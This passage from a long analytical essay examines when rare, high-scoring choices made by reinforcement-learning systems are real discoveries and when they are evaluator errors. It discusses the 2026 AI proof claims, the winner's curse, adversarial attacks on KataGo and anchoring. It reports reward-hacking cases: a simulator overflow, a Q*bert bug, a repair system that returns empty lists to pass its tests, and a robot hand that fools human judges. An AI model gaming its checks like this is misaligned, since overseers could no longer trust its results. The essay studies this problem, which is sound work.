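π(y) · (r(y) − R)

where R is the model's average reward. If a problem's only correct answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the average push is 0.0001. In practice, the push comes all at once or not at all. A group of eight responses contains that answer about once in 1,250 groups. In the other groups every reward is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. As *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out, the problems that most need new reasoning are the ones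 that provide no signal.

Arguments about these limits often refer to a model's support, the set of answers to which it gives a probability above zero. A language model gives every string of tokens some probability, so strictly speaking every proof is in its support. Yue and colleagues accept that even random tokens would include a correct solution, given an astronomically large number of samples. The important question is whether training reaches solutions that would take infeasibly many samples to find with the base model.

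Shrinking coverage needs an explanation beyond missed rare solutions. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) groups problems by how well the base model does on them, and traces the loss to those it solves only when given many attempts. On these, the trained model settles on one approach and loses others that would sometimes have worked. One likely reason is that a network uses the same weights for every problem, so a habit that works on most problems can displace an approach that only a few need. The paper offers a way to protect these rarer approaches, but says the method doesn't discover any that the base model lacks.

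A KL penalty wouldn't by itself cause such a loss if training reached the optimum. When rewards are 0 and 1, the optimal KL-regularized policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β) and keeps the relative probabilities of the correct answers the same. Pass@k would therefore rise on every problem at every k. If the base model solves a problem one time in 10,000, the trained model would solve it about 69% of the time with β = 0.1.

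The experiments came nowhere near the limit in the formula. When Yue's group added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, accuracy on the first try stayed about the same, but pass@128 was much lower than without the penalty. A penalty that small hardly restricts the optimum, so the trained models evidently fell short because training didn't find rare solutions or keep the ones the base model had.

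### Easier problems first, longer answers and tools

A curriculum, which orders problems from easy to hard, can make a rare solution common in stages. Suppose a problem requires two techniques, each of which the base model applies correctly one time in 100. The model solves the problem one time in 10,000, so training on that problem alone almost never produces a correct response to reinforce. On simpler problems that need only one of the techniques, one in 13 groups of eight responses contains a success. If training on those problems raises the success rate of each technique to 50%, the model solves the combined problem 25% of the time, and nine in ten groups contain a success.

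This is the same calculation as for stepwise search, with skills in place of edits, and it has the same weakness. Each skill has to be useful on its own, and the model has to be able to combine the two once it has both. If it can, training produces a model that reliably does something its base model almost never did, although the base model was capable of each part.

Longer responses also affect the comparison between trained and base models. If each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of working and the model can recognize success, a response that makes 100 attempts before answering succeeds 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to do this, because it rewards only the final answer. One response from the trained model may then contain as many attempts as a hundred short responses from the base model, so the two models no longer use equal compute at equal k.

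With tools, the model can get outside information partway through its answer. A program can run a calculation or reject a faulty step, and the model's next words then depend on the result. Yue's group suggested repeated interaction of this kind as one possible way past the limits they had found. The models in these studies were also small. According to Wen and colleagues, most groups used models with no more than 32 billion parameters because of the cost.

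OpenAI attributed its first major success in proof-writing to the same methods on a larger scale. In July 2025, an experimental model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad without tools. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) quotes one of the model's developers, who credited "general-purpose reinforcement learning" and more computation when answering. Another said that the model thought for hours, compared with seconds for an earlier model.

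### The proofs of 2026

In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had instead found existing solutions that the person who maintains the problem list didn't know about.

Within months, models were producing research results. In February 2026, an internal OpenAI model attempted the ten research problems of a challenge called First Proof. At least five attempts were probably correct, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, and experts found an error in another that OpenAI had been confident about. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* later presented ten selected results that an early version of Astra had produced on long-standing open problems. The tokens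 for all ten would have cost about $2,000.

On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven million-dollar problems set by the Clay Mathematics Institute. The proof shows that the equations for a moving fluid can break down in finite time. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 copies of the model worked together, after a smaller group had dealt with a related problem. The 10,000 copies exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or 13 million per copy.

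The largest release, on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results. OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI considers 63% of the 372 problems fully solved and claims to have solved special cases of another 27%. Most of the results are general proofs, and only 21% are counterexamples, which a search might find by trying many candidates. One proof shows that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis says that all its nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2.

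Some of these results have been checked more thoroughly than others. In October, 42% of them had a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement as written in Lean, but people still have to confirm that this statement matches the original problem. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet done so for the collection. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says that the mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release confirmed the results, but IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*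 says that they had not endorsed them.

A Lean proof may not verify the argument in the paper it accompanies. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean proof and the written paper on Navier–Stokes contain different arguments. Hansen thinks the Lean version solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs.

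Further claims came in the autumn:

- OpenAI said on 26 October that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically consistent. This is the first half of another million-dollar problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five outside physicists, convened by OpenAI, accepted the result on 10 November after checking that the Lean statement matched the problem.
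- In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had obtained with the company's model Claude. Researchers verified it within about a week, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a *Financial Times* report.
- OpenAI and Anthropic separately published proofs on 23 November that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) says that Anthropic's proof passed three independent proof-checking programs, but found no record of a full review by mathematicians.
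- OpenAI claimed a day later that the best possible exponent for matrix multiplication is exactly 2.25. That would settle the long-run question behind the searches of AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that the Lean proof covers only part of this result.

Even if some of these claims fail, language models can now prove theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades. The 2025 experiments on small models therefore don't set a limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve with a larger base model, longer responses and far more computation. Their findings may still be accurate for a fixed base model. OpenAI's most capable models differ from their predecessors in all these respects, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of the progress came from a better base model.

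### New ideas or known techniques

Many of the proofs build directly on human work. The Yang–Mills proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that ten Balabans would have finished the proof by the 1990s. In his view, the work was very complicated but faced no obvious obstacle. He expects the other half of the problem to take much longer because there is no such earlier work to build on.

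Ana Caraiani, a number theorist at Imperial College London, said the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was in many ways a victory of human mathematics, since it depends on structures that people created. The October result on the zeta function seems similar. Its text describes the main contribution as making two existing methods compatible, although it also proves a new sieve (a technique for counting primes). One commentator quoted by Leech and colleagues saw "nothing much" in the way of originality. The number theorist Frank Calegari was still surprised, because nobody had imagined proving something so strong without proving the full hypothesis.

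Credit for the ideas is sometimes disputed. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on a problem related to Navier–Stokes, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this, but says it began its effort after hearing a rumour that the two had solved a related problem. A team can learn even from a rumour like that which problem is worth assigning 10,000 agents to.

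Some results look less like a continuation of earlier human work. Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers is whether an algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues explain that the problem had stayed open because nobody could find a suitable formula to define the whole numbers within the fractions. The October proof doesn't need such a definition, but it relies on two other new results that nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. In late October, OpenAI also released a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a claim about the speed of algorithms that researchers had long assumed to be true. A model of how mathematicians choose their projects would presumably give a low probability to someone spending years trying to disprove it.

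Ryan Williams and Or Zamir noticed that an intermediate step in the matrix-multiplication paper appears to prove a lower bound on the size of Boolean circuits, which OpenAI hadn't mentioned. Williams says research in this area had been stuck since the early 1970s. The claim was still unconfirmed in early December. Root.cz reports that several of the November results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which would suggest that the models had developed a general tool as well as individual proofs.

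A proof can be improbable even if all its ingredients are known. The shoulder hit was a standard move long before AlphaGo played it on the fifth line. Five familiar techniques can each be fairly likely but almost never occur together, like the five edits in the earlier example. So Witten and Caraiani can be right about where the ideas came from, and a base model might still almost never write the proofs. A result's importance doesn't show how improbable it was either. In an article that The Straits Times republished as *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026), one mathematician told the New York Times that a person would have earned "an instant Fields Medal" for such work, but this is a judgement of the work's value.

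### The missing base-model probability

No developer appears to have published the probability of any of these proofs under the base model of the system that found it. For the trained system, the October release allows a rough estimate. Its 372 results from about 4,000 problems amount to 9.3%, or a surprise of 2.4 nats if the model made one attempt at each. According to Engadget, OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advised treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model. The 9.3% average also mixes easy problems with hopeless ones and full solutions with partial ones, and the zeta result didn't come from the standard procedure.

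That 9.3%, like the 25% that KataGo's network gives to move 37, comes from a system trained to succeed. The equivalent of the 1 in 10,000 figure would have to come from the base model. Without that figure, the new proofs can be compared with move 37 only indirectly.

Repeated sampling would be an expensive way to measure the base model's probability of success. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of an average October result at $100 to $1,000. If an attempt by the base model cost as much, 10,000 attempts at one problem would cost $1 million to $10 million. Even if all of them failed, the probability could still be as high as about 1 in 3,300. Computing the probability that the base model assigns to the finished text would not help either, because any text as long as the 199-page zeta paper is extremely improbable.

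A better equivalent of move 37 would be a single decision within a proof. Researchers could give the base model the problem and the argument up to the decisive idea, sample a few thousand continuations, and count how many propose that idea or another that works. The base model's training text would have to predate the proof. Mathematicians would also have to agree on which idea was decisive, which they can't yet do for some proofs. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist whose work benefited from the October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, told the *Financial Times* that he didn't know whether anyone understood it.

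The answer would also depend on where the researchers cut the text. After 50 pages of preparation, the decisive step may be the obvious next sentence, and the improbable choice may have been to start that preparation. AlphaZero's queen sacrifice raises the same difficulty because the bishop move that made it possible came several moves earlier and looked fairly ordinary.

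## When a rare, high-scoring choice is a discovery and when it is an error

A choice that a model of human behaviour rates as very unlikely is one that people hardly ever make, but it could be good or bad. To judge which it is, a program relies on an evaluator, which is anything that scores options, such as a value network, a set of tests or a human judge. Evaluators make mistakes, and when one scores a bad, rare option too high, the error looks much like a discovery at first.

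### Ten errors for every discovery

Suppose an agent considers 10,000 options that people almost never choose. One of them is excellent, and the evaluator gives it a high score. The evaluator also mistakenly gives high scores to 1 in 1,000 of the other 9,999, or about 10. Only one of the agent's roughly 11 high-scoring options is then a discovery.

Bayes' rule gives the general case. Let d be the share of options that are excellent, t the chance that the evaluator praises an excellent option, and f the chance that it praises one of the others. The probability that a praised option is excellent is then

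d·t / (d·t + (1 − d)·f)

In the example, d = 0.0001, t = 1 and f = 0.001, so the probability is 9%. The table shows how this probability changes with a better or worse evaluator.

| Other options wrongly praised | Errors per discovery | Chance that a praised option is excellent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 99% |

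A high score is trustworthy only when errors are rarer than discoveries. If one common move in ten is good and an evaluator mistakenly gives high scores to 1 in 1,000 of the others, about 99% of the common moves it scores highly are good. But if only 1 in 10,000 rare moves is good, the same error rate makes it wrong about roughly ten out of eleven of the rare moves it scores highly. A program can therefore have an excellent record on the moves people play and still be unreliable on rare ones.

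### Why the highest score is usually too high

An agent that maximizes picks the option its evaluator scores highest. If each score is the option's true value plus a random error, an option can come first because it is good or because its error is large and positive. Usually both contribute, so the winner's score is too high on average, even if the evaluator underrates options as often as it overrates them. Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. According to *Valuing Winners* (2026), Smith and Winkler introduced the second name in 2006.

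Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive the size of the effect for normally distributed values and errors. If true values have a standard deviation of s and errors have one of e, the winner's score exceeds its true value by an average of

κ · e² / √(s² + e²)

where κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are options. It is 1.03 for four options and about 3.85 for 10,000. With 10,000 options and s = e = 1, the winner scores 5.4 above the average option but is really only 2.7 above it. If e rises to 2, the winner scores 8.6 above the average and is really 1.7 above it, so a worse evaluator produces a winner that looks better and is worse.

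If all the errors are of similar size, the choice with the highest score is still the best bet, because correcting for the errors shrinks every score toward the average in the same proportion and leaves the order unchanged. When the sizes differ, the order can change. *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work that proved this and suggested subtracting a multiple of each estimate's standard deviation from the estimate. For example, if the moves in a position have an average winning chance of 50%, with a standard deviation of 3 points, a common move might score 54% with a typical error of 1 point, and a rare one 57% with a typical error of 5. After correction, the best estimates are 53.6% for the common move and 51.9% for the rare one.

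Errors are often larger for rare options, because the evaluator has learned from fewer examples of them. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate overall, but the option with the highest predicted benefit lies where data are sparse and has no real benefit. Sample splitting, which uses separate data to choose an option and to evaluate it, doesn't prevent this.

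Hu and Tang also measured the effect in loops that resemble FunSearch's. In each round, a language model wrote four new versions of its own instructions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of questions. With 16 questions, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those questions than on 600 others. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

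After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the new versions were real improvements. In theory, a loop should then accept a change only if it has a clear lead. If changes make the instructions 2 points worse on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and the test has an error of 5 points, the lead should be at least 5.6 points. But over whole runs, the stricter rules that Hu and Tang tried did no better than keeping whichever version scored higher. One possible reason is that the current version's score is often lucky too, which already makes it harder to beat.

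### Positions that KataGo misjudges

KataGo is far stronger than any person, but its evaluations can be badly wrong in rare positions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it. They kept KataGo fixed, trained the adversary on its own moves in games against KataGo, and let it use KataGo's network when looking ahead. With less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, the adversary learned to win more than 97% of games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations a move, a superhuman setting. When KataGo ran 10 million simulations a move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games, even though it lost to human amateurs.

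The adversary wins by steering the game towards positions that KataGo misjudges. It gets KataGo to build a group of stones that loops around and connects to itself, then surrounds and captures it. *Game analysis*, a page by the same researchers, says that such groups are normally very rare, and that KataGo's developer thinks programs of this type have trouble judging whether they are safe. Until move 189 of one game, KataGo could have saved its group with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might have found. In another game, its estimated chance of winning fell from 91% to below 1%, rose above 99% and fell again within 24 moves.

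Look-ahead search corrects some errors. The group's first adversary got KataGo to end the game too early. *Pass attack* reports that this adversary won 99% of games against KataGo without search but stopped working once KataGo searched even a little. The loops are harder for search to correct, presumably because it uses the same faulty network to evaluate the positions it reaches. In some positions, KataGo still missed the right move after a billion simulations.

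KataGo rarely makes errors in positions from ordinary games, but the adversary makes them common by searching for positions that cause them. An agent that maximizes a score can also make an evaluator's rare errors common, even without an adversary, because it favours choices that the evaluator overrates.

Other Go programs share the weakness. The adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, a program it had never trained against. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from the game records and used it without computer help to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones. Shared weaknesses make a second evaluator less useful as a check. In the Bayes example, a second evaluator with the same error rate would leave only 0.01 errors per discovery if its mistakes were independent, but five if it repeated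 half of the first one's mistakes.

KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions with such loops. The original adversary then won almost no games, but after further training it won 47% of games against the repaired program at 4,096 simulations a move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against newly trained adversaries. At 65,536 simulations a move, the adversaries won 56% of games against a version of KataGo that had trained on such positions for longer, 42% against a defender trained in turn with an attacker for nine rounds, and 78% against a program with a different type of network.

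Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any fixed attack, and the defences made new attacks harder to develop. But the defences didn't work well against variants of the loop that people handle about as easily as the original.

### Good moves that KataGo missed

An evaluator can also rate an excellent option too low. If it misses half of the excellent options in the Bayes example, its high-scoring choices include about 20 errors for each discovery instead of ten.

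One of KataGo's blind spots was the 120th problem in *Igo Hatsuyōron*, a Japanese collection from 1713. Many players consider this problem the hardest ever composed in Go. It involves very unusual shapes and fights so finely balanced that an early choice can matter 100 moves later. A blog post from Jane Street, the trading firm behind KataGo's early training runs, says that all earlier programs, including KataGo, had missed many of the key moves.

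KataGo's developer trained its strongest network on the problem for a week with 28 graphics processors. About 70% of the self-play games started from positions in the problem, mostly in variations that people or the program had already explored. The rest were ordinary games, to preserve KataGo's general strength. The developer gave it no information about which moves people thought best. He also set the points compensation in each game to KataGo's current estimate of a fair value, so that a single point could decide the result.

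By the end of the week, KataGo's analysis supported most of the surprising tactics people had found. It rediscovered one of the strangest, a move called the guzumi, only in the last few days. It also found apparent mistakes in some human analyses and three new moves along the main line. The best line known to people gave Black a win by three points, but with the new moves KataGo's estimate was a White win by one or two.

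The three moves were rare, highly rated and unconfirmed. Early human study seemed to support them, but the post says that this was not yet clear and that KataGo still misjudged some variations by a large margin. The guzumi is better evidence that the retraining worked, because people had found it independently.

KataGo has also missed good human moves in ordinary games. Fairbairn's *AI misses move of the year* describes a tactical move by the South Korean professional Park Junghwan that the national squad's coaches chose as the best of 2020. When forum members tried the position on several versions of KataGo, a small network had not found the move after 200,000 simulations. A version on a phone gave it a 16.9% chance of winning, compared with 73.9% for another move. Once the user played it on the board, however, KataGo immediately rated White as winning. KataGo's developer replied that older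 networks have trouble finding the move but newer ones should find it. A low score can therefore mean that the search has barely examined an option, as may also have happened with Lee Sedol's move 78.

### Exploits that look like discoveries

Go has fixed rules for deciding who wins. In many other tasks, people write the scoring rule, and a program can earn a high score in ways they didn't intend. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects such cases from researchers who use simulated evolution, which repeatedly varies candidate solutions and keeps those that score best.

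In 1997, Robert Feldt was looking for software to stop aircraft smoothly as they landed on a carrier. He expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They applied a braking force too large for the simulator to store, so the stored value rolled over to zero and the scoring rule treated the landing as perfectly gentle.

Another group used an evolutionary method to play the arcade game Q\*bert. Their program found a sequence of moves that completed the first level without starting the second, after which it could collect points indefinitely. It scored nearly a million, compared with a previous record of about 24,000. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug even after decades of play.

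These two solutions look as inventive as move 37 if we judge them only by how surprising they were and how well they scored. People can also make the opposite mistake and take a discovery for an error. Babak Hodjat found that simulated evolution had solved a signal-routing task with what seemed to be too few rules. He and his colleagues suspected a scoring error, so they tested the solution on every possible input, and it was correct each time. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the system evaluated them.

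Using human judges doesn't remove the problem. In *AI Finds A Way*, a sequel to the earlier collection, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which people watched video clips and judged whether a robot hand was grasping an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Dharna and colleagues argue that the same optimization process leads to both breakthroughs and exploits.

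### Playing on, running code and checking proofs

Feldt and Hodjat both had surprisingly good solutions, and each needed a check beyond the original score to show whether the solution was real. How much such a check can establish depends on the field.

Playing on tests a move in a game, but a single result is weak evidence. Lee Sedol's move 78 won against AlphaGo, though several professionals later concluded that correct play refutes it. To confirm that a move raises the chance of winning from 50% to 52%, a program would need to play about 5,000 games with the move and 5,000 without it, and even then the difference would be only about two standard errors. More games don't help if both players share a blind spot. KataGo had trained on games against itself for more than 15,000 GPU-days when Wang and colleagues found the loops.

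For many algorithms, running code can show definitively whether a result is correct. To check FunSearch's cap set of 512 points, a program takes each of the 130,816 pairs of points, works out the one point that would complete a line, and confirms that it is not in the set. To check a new scheme for multiplying 4×4 matrices, a program adds up the scheme's 47 or 48 terms and compares the result with an array of 4,096 numbers. If the checking program is correct, it never accepts a wrong answer, so FunSearch could try millions of candidates without accumulating errors. An algorithm's speed is harder to confirm, because measurements are noisy and depend on the machine.

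Passing a test also shows only that the output has the properties the test checks. Lehman and colleagues describe a program-repair system that had to fix a faulty sorting routine. The tests checked only whether the output was in order, so the system passed them by always returning an empty list. AlphaDev's evaluator compared the output with the correctly sorted list, so always returning an empty list would fail.

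A proof in Lean is similarly exact. The checker would reject a proof with a sign error like the one that made OpenAI withdraw three of its October manuscripts. People still have to compare the formal statement with the original problem, but that usually takes far less work than checking a long proof by hand.

Most decisions outside these fields have no comparable check. Nobody can try out a national policy 5,000 times, and a plan can pass every test and still do harm that nobody thought to test for.

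### What an anchor filters out

An anchored agent avoids most rare options without having to know which ones are errors. Suppose its limit makes each of the eleven praised options in the Bayes example 100 times less likely. It then avoids 99% of the errors and misses 99% of the discoveries, and the praised options it still chooses include ten errors for each discovery, as before.

Whether this is a good trade depends on the stakes. If a discovery gains G and an error loses L, an agent that picks one of the eleven options at random gains (G − 10L)/11 on average. Rejecting them all is better unless G is more than 10L. With an evaluator that makes only 0.01 errors per discovery, rejecting them all is better only if L is more than 100G. An anchor is therefore most useful where the evaluator is poor and errors could be disastrous, which is the situation the quantilizer's cost bound is meant for.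 It is least useful for problems like cap sets, where a program can check every answer.

Anchoring is better than a neutral filter because the evaluator probably makes fewer errors on common options, and because people may avoid an option for good reasons that the score leaves out. Lehman and colleagues describe a search for the arrangement of underground rock that would best explain the echoes of controlled explosions. The winning layouts were chaotic piles of rock that scored very highly on a standard geological criterion, but an expert said that nobody with even the smallest experience of seismic data would accept them. A model trained on geologists' proposals would presumably have given them almost no probability.

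The type of anchor also matters. The Q\*bert bug scored about 40 times the previous record. A margin that large would have given a KL-regularized agent a very strong incentive to use the bug, but it would not have affected a quantilizer, which uses only the ranking of choices by score.

But human habits also contain errors, and an anchor preserves them. In poker, people usually bet between a quarter of the pot and the whole pot. Libratus, a program that beat top professionals in 2017, sometimes bet around $10,000 when the pot held about $100. Noam Brown, who led its development, says in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that many top players had ignored such overbets because they associated them with very bad play. Overbets turned out to be extremely effective with the right hands in the right situations, and they have since become much more popular in high-stakes games.

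The professionals reasoned much as in the Bayes example. Most of the overbets they had seen probably were mistakes, but they dismissed the good ones too. An agent anchored to the professional games of 2016 would have made the same error.

A low prior is therefore strong evidence against an option only if people have considered it and rejected it for good reasons. Go professionals had at least considered the fifth-line shoulder hit. Nobody had considered the particular scheme that multiplies 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, so we can't judge its quality from its absence in human work.

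People also avoid some choices because of the risk, even if those choices might do better on average. Diplodocus, a Diplomacy program whose training drew heavily on human play, often opened as Germany by building fleets instead of armies, which left its border with France weak. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, says this got very good results and suspects he could raise his own average by copying it. He still doesn't play the full opening, because he hates the idea of throwing away a game he would otherwise do well in. A model trained on games like his would give the opening a low probability, and an agent anchored to that model would tend to avoid it too, even if its designers didn't want it to be so cautious.
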